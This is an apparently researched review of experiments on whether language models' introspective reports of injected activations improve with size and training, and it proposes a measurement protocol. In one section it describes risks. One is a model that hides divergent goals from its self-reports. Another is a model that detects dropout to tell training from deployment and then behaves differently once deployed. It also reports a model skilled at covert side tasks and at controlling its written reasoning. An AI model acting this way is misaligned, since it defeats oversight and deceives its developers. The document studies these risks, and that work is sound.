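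Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed with at least about 80% accuracy. Their results differed when they saw only one sentence and had to answer yes or no to whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest usable strength, most said "yes" in at least 66% of dropout trials and 95.9% of noise trials, but Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B did less well. Gemma 4 is a recent release, so newer models don't always do better.

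The models differed more when asked whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Only Qwen3 32B and the newer Qwen3.8 27B became more accurate on both kinds as the disturbance grew stronger. They also improved when Fornasiere and colleagues replaced "dropout" and "noise" with "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". The two models therefore seem to connect the disturbance with what the words mean. Six of the eight models had between 24 and 36 billion parameters, and four of those six did not improve on both kinds. Qwen3 14B did not either, so size may matter within the Qwen family, but it does not explain the differences between families.

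### More parameters in the same family

Comparing models of different sizes within one family is a better test of the effect of size, because their developer trains them in similar ways. Two independent researchers ran injection tests on the same six Qwen2.5 assistants, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on Coder, a 32-billion-parameter version specialised for programming.

*Introspection at scale* reports 24,600 trials with four concepts: silence, fear, celebration and ocean. The net score is the share of injection trials the model passed minus the share of control trials it failed. *Same size, different mind* used six concepts and 216 injection trials per model, and required a coherent reply that named the concept.

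| Model | Net score in *Introspection at scale* | Refusals in *Introspection at scale* | Claimed an injection in *Same size, different mind* | Named the concept in *Same size, different mind* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | −34.8 | 19.8% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 1.5B | −12.8 | 19.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 3B | +28.4 | 3.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 7B | +31.3 | 3.1% | 30.6% | 0% |
| 14B | +41.1 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
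| 32B | −48.8 | 43.9% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Coder 32B | +58.5 | 0% | not given | 2.3% |

The two studies' results differ most for the two largest assistants. In one study, the 14B model has the best score of the six assistants and the 32B model has the worst. In the other, the 14B model hardly ever claims an injection, while the 32B model claims the most and never claims one on control trials.

The 32B model's score of −48.8 comes from how the test was scored. The model often replied that, as an AI, it has no thoughts to report. *Introspection at scale* counted these refusals as failures on control trials, where denying an injection is arguably correct. Without the refusals, the 32B model scores +20.0, still less than half the 14B model's score. The paper concludes that introspection does grow with size up to 32B, since Coder, which never refuses, scores highest. But this conclusion relies on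 comparing five ordinary assistants with one programming model. Nobody ran smaller Coder models in this test, so Coder's lead could come entirely from its post-training.

*Same size, different mind* concludes the opposite, that size makes no difference and post-training does, based on even less evidence. Coder named the concept 5 times in 216 trials, and the ordinary 32B model never did. If both models had the same true rate, all five successes would come from Coder about 3% of the time.

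The grading probably explains much of the disagreement. After an injection of "silence", one of the replies that *Introspection at scale* presents as striking mentions "a sense of quiet" but doesn't claim that anyone injected a thought. Merely pushing the model towards the word would produce the same reply. "Silence" also raised the average considerably, with a net score of 66.2 across the three middle sizes, compared with 16.8 for "ocean".

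### Finding the altered sentence

Larger models have a clearer advantage when the task is to locate an injected concept instead of saying whether there was one. A researcher on the forum LessWrong tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters by showing them five sentences, injecting a concept into one and asking which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each model made 500 predictions. The ability appeared at around 1 billion parameters and improved steadily with size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at its best layer, though only on 50 predictions.

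*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* repeated the test with 1,000 concept vectors per model. At the best layer and strength, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than guessing, one with 3 billion was right about 65% of the time, and one with 8 billion about 88%. On abstract concepts, three Gemma 4 models identified the stronger of two injections about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, in order of increasing size. The largest has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for any one token, about as many as the middle model, so it is larger than that model only in total parameters.

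The advantage depends on choosing the best setting for each model. With ten sentences, where guessing would score 10%, the three Llama models' scores averaged 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% over a range of layers and strengths. The order is the same, but the largest model's score is much closer to chance than to 88%.

Whether the task measures introspection is also doubtful. Readers of the forum report ran their own controls on Qwen2.5 14B. The model chose the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when they asked about an injected thought, and 90.0% of the time when they asked which sentence was the most abstract. It chose that sentence only 4.6% of the time when they asked which one it preferred, so the injection does not attract every answer. The model seems to pick the injected sentence because the injection makes it stand out in some way.

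Sentences that were odd for ordinary reasons had the same effect. With no injection, Qwen2.5 14B always picked a sentence full of typing errors as the one containing the injected thought, and it picked a sentence in French 87% of the time. When one sentence had typing errors and another had the injection, it chose the misspelt one in 94% of trials. Warning it that one sentence might be a decoy barely changed this. A larger model may be better at choosing the odd one out, which would raise its score even if it had no better access to its own states.

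### More training at the same size

Rubin and colleagues separated size from capability by following a single model, OLMo 3 32B, through its training, during which it learns more while its number of parameters stays fixed. At each stage they repeated their nine-sentence test, injecting at the first layer, and compared the model's answer with that of a classifier applied to its activations.

| Stage | Classifier | Model's own answer |
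| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier beat the 11.1% expected from guessing even on a network whose parameters were still random, because attention copies traces of any disturbance to later tokens. After very little training, the classifier could identify the location almost perfectly from the activations, while the model's own answers were still guesses. Nearly all the later improvement therefore came from the model's better use of information it already had.

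This is good evidence that reports can improve with capability when size stays the same. The achievement is less impressive, though, because a very simple method can read off what the model is learning to report. Rubin and colleagues caution that success here may not extend to harder tasks, such as explaining how the model reached an answer. The figures also depend on where the injection goes, and at layer 6 the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time.

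### Large models that fail and small models that succeed

Size alone does not seem to be enough to pass Lindsey's main test. An independent researcher tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and recorded no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The researcher injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the network, where injections had worked best in Opus 4.1. Weak injections left the replies coherent but with no sign of the concept, while strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of gibberish, such as long strings of the word "caps". No strength produced a reply that was both coherent and correct. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training combined with the size of its largest models.

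The 400 trials used only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters. Other models detect some concepts on every trial and others never, so Llama could easily miss both of these. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely. More importantly, Lederman and Mahowald got Llama 3.1 405B to report injections when they tried 821 concepts, although it could not reliably name the concepts. The null result shows that size does not guarantee success on the strict test, but the model may still detect some injections.

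Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their own activations. The experiments altered activations at layer 16, without adding any nameable concept, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that a model gives a stronger sign of noticing a change on an altered trial than on an unaltered one, so 0.5 means guessing. The two models with the most data, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had a combined score of 0.5007. Classifiers detected the change from the two models' activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

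Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence in that answer after an alteration. Its confidence scored 0.647. As in other experiments, the answer conveyed less information than the model had. Ferrara leaves open whether larger models would do better.

Training can make up for a model's small size. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to report concepts injected at a single token. Its accuracy on concepts outside the training set rose from 0.4% to 85%, and its false positive rate fell from 6.7% to zero. Opus 4.1, which had no such training, scored 20%. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, smaller Llama models scored higher than larger ones after training. Their average scores at finding the altered sentence were 60.6% for the smallest, 34.7% for the middle one and 28.3% for the largest.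 This rules out size as a limit on this particular task, but it doesn't show that the smallest model is the best at introspection, because the test used the same injection strengths for all three models and these may not disturb them equally.

Comparisons between model families are no more consistent. Qwen3-235B still detected injections when restricted to a rigid answer format, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B reported almost none in that format, which is consistent with size helping. But on Singh and colleagues' two-way test, Llama 3.1 70B scored above the published figure for Claude. Naphade and colleagues tested how well models know their own behaviour. They found that frontier models have privileged access to it, but that success with one model or task does not carry over straightforwardly to another.

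### Reasons to expect growth

Lindsey suggests three ways that monitoring its own processing could help a language model. An assistant has to recognise text attributed to it that someone else wrote. Any language model can better judge how predictable the next part of a text will be if it knows how likely the text so far was. And a model that writes dialogue has to keep track of what its characters, including the assistant, are thinking. A more capable model should be better at all three.

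The evidence supports a link between introspection and capability for prefilled words, where Opus 4 and 4.1 relied most on their earlier activations, but supports it less well for injected thoughts. In Opus 4.1, detecting injected thoughts depends most on a different layer than recognizing prefilled words does, so a model could get better at recognizing prefilled words without getting better at detecting injected thoughts. Every Claude model could also tell an injected concept from the text, which suggests that tracking what a character is thinking does not require an especially capable model.

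A more capable model also forms more abstract concepts, so it should have more to report. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, and the two Qwen models that could label dropout and noise must have had some concept of each. But Gemma 3 27B never detected "irony" or "karma", which it surely represents. Which layers hold the information may also limit what a model can report. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments on learned preferences, only the largest model described its preferences well, but a smaller one improved markedly once the researchers confined its preferences to earlier layers, so size did not explain the whole difference.

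The remaining argument is that current models can do more than they show. This is hard to dispute for detection, which improved in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* when refusals were removed. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability*, which proposes training models to explain themselves, expresses optimism that the approach will "become practical with scale". But hidden ability only means that current models could score higher, not that the ability grows from one model to the next. It also weakens the existing evidence for growth, since Opus 4.1 may have scored highest only because its post-training hid less of its ability.

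Improvements from training may also be narrow. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect concept vectors with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training did much to improve the model's control over its own concepts.

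### Reasons to doubt it

Predicting human text trains a model to sound introspective, which it can do without introspecting. A reader commenting on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* calls this "training in acting". On this view, a more capable model would be better at sounding introspective. The reader allows for an exception if a model's processing were close enough to human thought, because introspecting might then be the shortest way to imitate someone who does.

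Rubin and colleagues' results count against the strong version of this argument. OLMo learned to find the altered sentence through text prediction alone, before any post-training, and it could not have worked out the answer from the text of the prompt. Text prediction can therefore produce reports that depend on a model's activations. It is less clear whether it can produce richer reports, because base models are bad at reporting whether there was an injection.

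Post-training can also replace a model's reports with stock answers. The Qwen2.5 32B assistant refused on about 65% of control trials but 23% of injection trials, and at the highest injection strength it never refused. A developer who trained such denials into each new model would make introspection appear to decline even if the ability were improving. Training could also have the opposite effect. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessments, warns that a company that relies on self-reports and internal signs of emotion may end up training the model to produce good ones. Reports would then improve from release to release while becoming less informative. No published test separates these effects for the Claude models.

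Fluency is a separate problem because good writing makes an invented account more convincing. The larger Qwen2.5 model did produce fewer false alarms. With nothing injected, the 0.5B model failed 56% of control trials, often with evocative descriptions of its experience, while the 14B model failed 1.4%. But these scores do not measure whether a model embellishes a correct report, as Opus 4.1 did when it added Orion and the Big Dipper to its "constellations". A more capable model could make fewer false claims of detection and still embellish its true ones more persuasively.

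The evidence supports the view that introspection improves on narrow tasks, especially detecting a disturbance, and shows that both longer training and targeted training can produce this improvement. It does not show that more capable models will have better access to their own states in general. The main reason to suspect that they will is the Claude comparison, which cannot separate the effects of capability from those of post-training.

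### What depends on the answer

If introspection becomes reliable, users and developers could learn things from a model that are hard to find out otherwise. Lindsey expects such a model could report how uncertain it is, point out gaps in its reasoning and explain why it did something. It might also report an internal problem before its behaviour showed any sign of it.

The same access would help a model that had reason to mislead. It might notice that its goals differ from those its developers intended and leave this out of its reports. Lindsey thinks interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, might then have to focus on building "lie detectors" to check what models say about themselves. Some related abilities are already improving. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning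 and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Controlling written reasoning does not require introspection, but a model that could also tell which of its internal states were worth hiding would be even harder to monitor.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a more specific risk. Some developers use dropout only during training, so a model that can recognise dropout in its own activations could tell whether it is being trained, whatever the prompt contains. It would then have an incentive to give the answers its developers want during training, to avoid being changed, and to behave differently once deployed. The models in the study were not trained with dropout, according to their technical reports, and nothing suggests that they used the signal this way.

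If introspection does not become reliable, people may trust models' self-reports too much. Developers already ask models to review their own work and state how confident they are, and many people will accept a fluent answer without checking it. Ferrara argues that any safety method that relies on a model's self-reports needs checking against the model's activations. In those experiments, the activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers, so a monitor could have detected it by reading the activations but not by asking the model.

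## How to measure improvement from one model to the next

A developer could run Lindsey's test on every new model and compare the success rates. If the rates rose, newer models might have better access to their internal states. But the rates could also rise because newer models answer "yes" more readily, because the injections disturb them more, or because the researchers searched harder for a layer that worked. Two models' scores are comparable only if such differences can't explain the gap.

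### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

How often a model says "yes" depends on how well it can tell injection trials from control trials, and also on how much evidence it takes to produce a "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, estimates the two separately. It treats the evidence on each trial as a single number. The numbers form one bell curve for control trials and another, usually higher, for injection trials, and the answer is "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives these formulas:

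d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The response threshold, c, is measured from the point midway between them, and a positive c means the model leans towards "no". A model that says "yes" equally often on both kinds of trial has a d′ of 0.

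Removing refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. We can't directly calculate whether its sensitivity also rose, because the formula uses z(0), which is minus infinity. A common remedy is to treat zero false positives in n control trials as a rate of 0.5/(n + 1). The table shows the result for two possible values of n. Only the uncorrected rates come from Macar and colleagues, and the calculation was done for this report.

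| Version of Gemma | Detection rate | False positive rate used | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, if there were 100 control trials | 10.8% | 0.50% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Ordinary, if there were 500 control trials | 10.8% | 0.10% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

With 100 control trials, removing refusals seems to raise d′ from about 1.3 to 1.8. With 500, d′ stays near 1.8, so a lower threshold could account for the whole gain in detection. Gemma behaves the same way in both cases, and only the number of uneventful control trials differs.

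The correction also hides a lot of uncertainty. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would put the ordinary model's d′ at only 0.64. The two versions would be equally sensitive if the ordinary model's true rate were about 0.12%, or one false positive in roughly 860 control trials. Telling whether the true rate is above or below that would take thousands of control trials.

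d′ is hard to estimate when a model raises no false alarms on control trials. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model had a hit rate of 100%, so the differences in d′ reflected only their false alarms. Conversely, if no model in a comparison raises a false alarm and all have the same number of control trials, d′ ranks them exactly as their detection rates do.

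One way to keep both rates above zero is to use several prompts, including some that make the model readier to say "yes". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether changing the prompt in this way mostly moves the threshold, as the theory assumes. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was near 0% or 100%, the threshold moved reliably every time and d′ only three times. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The theory therefore holds approximately, at least for the judgements in that study, but a d′ difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two models would mean little.

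Recording the log-odds of "yes", as several of the open-model studies did, is better still. Researchers can then calculate how often a randomly chosen injection trial scores higher than a randomly chosen control trial, which does not depend on the threshold. If the bell curves describe the scores well, a d′ of 1.8 means the injection trial scores higher about 90% of the time.

### Where to inject, and how strongly

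Sensitivity depends on the strength of the injection as well as the model. At strength 4, the ordinary Gemma detects 38.2% of injections, which gives a d′ of about 2.3 if there were 100 control trials. By the same calculation, doubling the strength raised d′ about twice as much as removing refusals did.

Lindsey compared the Claude models, each at its best layer and strength. This is fair to models whose useful layers lie at different depths, but the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the model's true success rate. If that rate is 10% at every setting and a researcher runs 50 trials at each of 20 settings, the best setting will score between 18% and 19% on average. A previous model tested at only five settings would probably look worse, even if its true success rate were the same.

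As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the settings on one set of concepts and test them on another. Zou and colleagues did part of this by choosing the layer and strength on separate calibration trials.

Using one fixed setting for all models avoids searching for each model's best setting, but it can favour some models over others. Rubin and colleagues used the setting at which the finished OLMo model answered best and applied it to all the earlier checkpoints. Some of those checkpoints might have done better at other settings, so the comparison could exaggerate the improvement. The setting had a large effect even on the finished model, which did far worse when they injected at layer 6.

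Peak and average scores can also give very different impressions. In the ten-sentence task in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters both reached 100% at their best setting before any special training, but their averages over all settings were not far above chance. Publishing the score at every setting would let readers see both the peak and the average.

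Matching injection strength is harder. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that raw concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so the same nominal strength in Lindsey's method produces a much larger injection at layer 41. Scaling the vector to the length of the model's activations fixes this, but the injections may still disrupt the model by different amounts.

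A random control vector usually disturbs a model less than a concept vector of the same length, which makes the concept vector look more distinctive than it is. Ferrara therefore proposes matching the two by their effect, such as how much they change the model's next-token probabilities. The same method could equalise injections across models, but it is difficult in practice. Ferrara matched the effects in one model, overshot in another and used simpler controls for the rest.

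Matching by effect has its own bias. Networks can partly compensate for damage, so a newer model that compensates better will need a larger injection to show the same effect, and that larger injection might be easier to notice. A claim of improvement is therefore more convincing if it holds under both kinds of matching.

### Prompts, elicitation and graders

A comparison should use many prompts, because adding a document to a prompt can change how the models rank, as it did in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. It should also include control trials for each prompt and report how often the newer model scores higher, as well as the average difference.

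Even a change of answer labels between two studies could easily be mistaken for improvement from one model generation to the next. In Zou and colleagues' task, Llama 3.1 8B found the altered word 71.6% of the time when the labels were digits in order, but only 27.2% when they were number words in random order. Gemma 3 12B fell from 84.2% to 39.0% with the same change.

Researchers also have to decide whether to measure a model's default behaviour or the best they can elicit. Users can judge from the default score how far to trust an ordinary reply. The elicited score is closer to what the network can do, since training may have taught the model to deny an ability it has. If only the default score rises between two releases, the newer model's post-training probably hides less of its ability. Researchers also need to put equal effort into eliciting each model's best performance, for example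 by using the same number of prompts and training examples, or the better-studied model will have an advantage.

When a second model grades the replies, changing the grader can also change the scores. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, the null result described in the previous section, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with similar criteria. A stricter grader might reject "language itself, or perhaps poetry?", a reply that Lindsey's grader accepted. The raw replies from the null result are public, so anyone can regrade them. For a series of models, the simplest safeguard is to regrade all the old replies whenever the grader changes. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the first token of the answer.

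### What each kind of question rules out

A good score can have several explanations, and each way of asking the question eliminates different ones.

| Question | What a good score rules out | What could still explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an injected thought? | Saying "yes" regardless of the injection | A push towards "yes" or a loss of confidence |
| Which concept is it? | Noticing a disturbance without any information about its content | A push towards saying the word |
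| Which of two injections is stronger? | A general push towards "yes" | A reaction to the size of the disturbance |
| Which sentence contains the injection? | A general push towards "yes" | Picking whatever stands out |
| Is it an injection, an odd prompt or neither? | Calling every oddity an injection | Reading the prompt carefully and inferring the rest |
| Can the model beat an outside predictor? | Working out the answer from what the outsider can see | Self-simulation, or an outsider that is too weak |

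Earlier experiments offer partial fixes for some of these weaknesses, such as unrelated control questions for the yes-or-no format and shuffled lists for naming.

Raw percentages from different formats are not comparable. A score of 20% is no better than guessing when the model chooses among five sentences, but it is far above chance in Lindsey's test, where the model has to volunteer the concept and never raises a false alarm. A model may also improve in one format and not in another, which a combined score would hide. Ferrara refuses to merge the results into one number because the data give no basis for weighting them.

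When a newer model scores higher than an older one, the outside predictor shows whether the gain reflects better introspective access or an easier task. In an invented example, an older model predicts its own answers with 60% accuracy and an outside predictor reaches 50%. For a newer model, the figures are 80% and 75%. The newer model scores 20 points higher, but its lead over the outside predictor has fallen from 10 points to 5, perhaps because its behaviour is more regular and so easier for anyone to predict.

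The result depends on how good the outsider is, and Song and colleagues' definition limits only the outsider's computation. Ferrara's design calls for the best of three outsiders: a fresh copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible outputs. So far Ferrara has used only the fresh copy, the weakest of the three. That was enough for a negative result, because the models could not beat even the fresh copy, but a positive result would require all three. The input-only classifiers that Singh and colleagues used would be easy to add.

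### Problems that grow with time

Lindsey's prompts and word lists are public, so newer models' training data may include them. This is less of a problem than it would be for an ordinary exam, because the correct answer on each trial depends on whether the researcher injects something, which can't be learned from a paper.

Reading about the test could still change how a model answers. The document that helped Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen models included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, and a model that had learned the same material in training might not need to be shown it. Such a model might also claim an injection more often when there was none, as Llama did when given the document. A model that knew the list of 50 concepts could guess from the list when it detected something but couldn't name the concept.

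New concepts and new wording would reduce these effects. Researchers could also test each model with and without the document. If a newer model outperforms an older one only when neither has the document, the older model may have lacked just the information. This check is imperfect because the document lowers some models' scores.

Training on the test is a bigger threat. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, such training raised the smallest Llama model's average score at finding the altered sentence far above those of the larger models without this training. If a developer included such exercises in post-training, scores would improve suddenly, and outsiders might never learn why.

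Other tasks can test whether the training produced a broader ability. According to the same paper, the gains carried over to judging which of two injections is stronger, where the model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing would score 50%, so the trained model's average was barely above chance, although it reached 100% at its best setting. Training with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the average sentence score only to 14.9%, where guessing would score 10%. A fair test therefore needs kinds of vectors and questions that were not used in training, and developers should say whether they trained on anything similar.

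Access to models may be the hardest of these problems to solve. In the comments on the Llama 3.1 405B result, its author and a reader agree that the decisive experiment would be to run Sridharan's test on Claude, asking about one concept while injecting another, and that only someone at Anthropic could do it. Open models are not a complete substitute, partly because outsiders may be able to afford to run the largest ones only in compressed form, as in the Llama experiment. Ferrara never pools compressed and full-precision runs, because compression changes the activations that the experiment alters.

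Developers could help by running a protocol written by outsiders and publishing the result of every trial. They would also need to keep the weights of retired models, so that when a test is improved, it can be run on older models as well as new ones.

### Checkpoints and model families

Open checkpoints avoid many of these problems. Successive checkpoints of one model have the same architecture, so "layer 24" refers to the same place in each, and researchers know what training happened in between. Rubin and colleagues used OLMo's checkpoints to separate the information in the model's activations from the model's ability to report it. They also cite Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that the ability to locate dropout and noise emerges during OLMo's pretraining, so the results from two kinds of disturbance agree.

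Comparisons between checkpoints still need control trials. Rubin and colleagues also ran a version with no question and no mention of an experiment, and trained a classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations on later text. In networks with random parameters, the classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% when nothing was injected. They wanted to know how training changes this accuracy, but the pretrained model's control scores were unexpectedly high. They could not explain why, so they drew no conclusion. Without those controls, a researcher would probably have reported a change.

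A checkpoint series is limited because it follows only one model. Post-training can also change the threshold abruptly, as it did in OLMo, so researchers need to measure d′ at every stage of a series that runs from the base model to the assistant. Comparing models of different sizes within a family tests the effect of parameter count instead. This comparison is slightly less controlled because the models also differ in depth and sometimes in how long they were trained. Neither method can show whether Claude's next version will introspect better than its last, but both can show whether capability and introspection tend to rise together when little else changes.

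### Translating activations into text

For states that nobody injected, there is no answer key. A natural language autoencoder offers a rough outside check by turning a model's activations into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction ĥ, which the researchers score as

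score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

A researcher could compare these descriptions with what the model says about itself. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The researcher could ask the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test, and check whether newer models' answers agree with the descriptions more often.

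Agreement would not prove that either was right. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a deeper problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

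The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, so the two may also share habits, such as defaulting to the same wrong guess. If they do, their agreement is less independent than it looks.

Injections can test the autoencoder itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3 8B. An autoencoder trained to read layer 24 mentioned the injected concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. A version that read many layers at once was more sensitive. Rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate but less likely to mention the injected concept.

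Their results also show why it is hard to compare successive models using autoencoders. All the autoencoders' scores rose in the first 100 rounds of training, but after that some kept rising while others levelled off or fell, even as reconstruction improved. Two models' autoencoders could therefore have the same reconstruction score but differ in how well they reveal a particular state. Autoencoders may also be unable to reveal some states. Longer training and better designs did not help them show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

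An autoencoder is therefore most useful as a second source of evidence, after researchers have measured its detection and false positive rates on injections in each model. A disagreement between the autoencoder and the model's report is a reason to investigate with other methods.

### A protocol

No published study combines all these precautions. The following design would, and most of its parts already exist. The numbers are suggestions.

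1. Test at least four checkpoints of one open model, three sizes from one family and three successive releases from one frontier developer. The developer would have to run the last group.
2. Publish the prompts, settings, scoring rules and the size of difference that will count as growth before running anything.
3. Choose 300 concepts that appear in no published list. Use 100 to select settings and 200 for the final test, and compute the vectors separately for each model.
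4. Inject at five relative depths and five strengths. Match the strengths once by length relative to the activations and once by effect on the next-token probabilities. Report a shared setting, each model's best setting on the selection concepts, and the average over all settings.
5. Stop the injection before asking the question, so that it cannot directly alter how the model reads the question or writes the answer.
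6. Use ten prompts, some with entirely new wording, and make equal efforts to elicit the ability from every model. Report default and elicited results separately.
7. For each model and prompt at the main settings, run 1,000 injection trials (five for each test concept) and 1,000 control trials. Add trials with odd prompts, with random vectors matched by effect, and with unrelated questions.
8. Record the log-odds of the first token. Ask the model to locate the injection and pick the concept from a shuffled list as well as answer yes or no. If free-form replies need grading, use the same grader for all models and check a sample by hand.
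9. Run the strongest available outside predictors on the same trials, and include a model fine-tuned to detect injections. If the fine-tuned model fails, the test is faulty.

Recording log-odds makes this many trials practical. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, it takes several orders of magnitude less compute than estimating small changes in probability from sampled replies.

Measuring a difference in d′ takes many trials. Ferrara estimates that 32 items would give a 95% confidence interval about 1.2 units wide, more than twice the apparent gain from removing Gemma's refusals. With 1,000 trials of each kind, a detection rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5%, the difference between two models would be accurate to about ±0.2 if the trials were independent. Trials that share a concept are not fully independent, so the real margin would be somewhat wider, and the analysis should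 group trials by concept.

A reasonable threshold for improvement would be a rise in d′ of at least 0.3 from each frontier release to the next, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. A rise of 0.3 is about twice the average change that *Represented but misread* found when only the response bias was supposed to change. The rise should appear on most of the prompts, at both the shared and the individually chosen settings, and with both default and elicited behaviour. It should also remain after subtracting any shift on unrelated questions. Newer models should be better at locating injections and at telling them from odd prompts, and their lead over the outside predictors should grow. If the checkpoints and the model family showed the same trend, capability would be a more likely cause than a peculiarity of one company's post-training.

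If the detection rate rises while sensitivity (d′) stays level and the response criterion (c) falls, the newer model is only more likely to say "yes". If it gets better at locating injections but confuses them with odd prompts as often as before, it has only become better at spotting anomalies.

Even passing every test would show only that models have improved at reporting injected states. To support a broader claim, researchers should also show that the same models improve at reporting states that nobody injected, such as randomly weighted preferences instilled through training.

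Finding no improvement would also be informative, provided the researchers report how large an improvement the data rule out. Ferrara did this for detection with an equivalence test, which finds the largest effect compatible with the data. Applied to successive models, the test might show that d′ rose by less than 0.1 per release. That would be much stronger evidence against improvement than a statistically nonsignificant difference alone.
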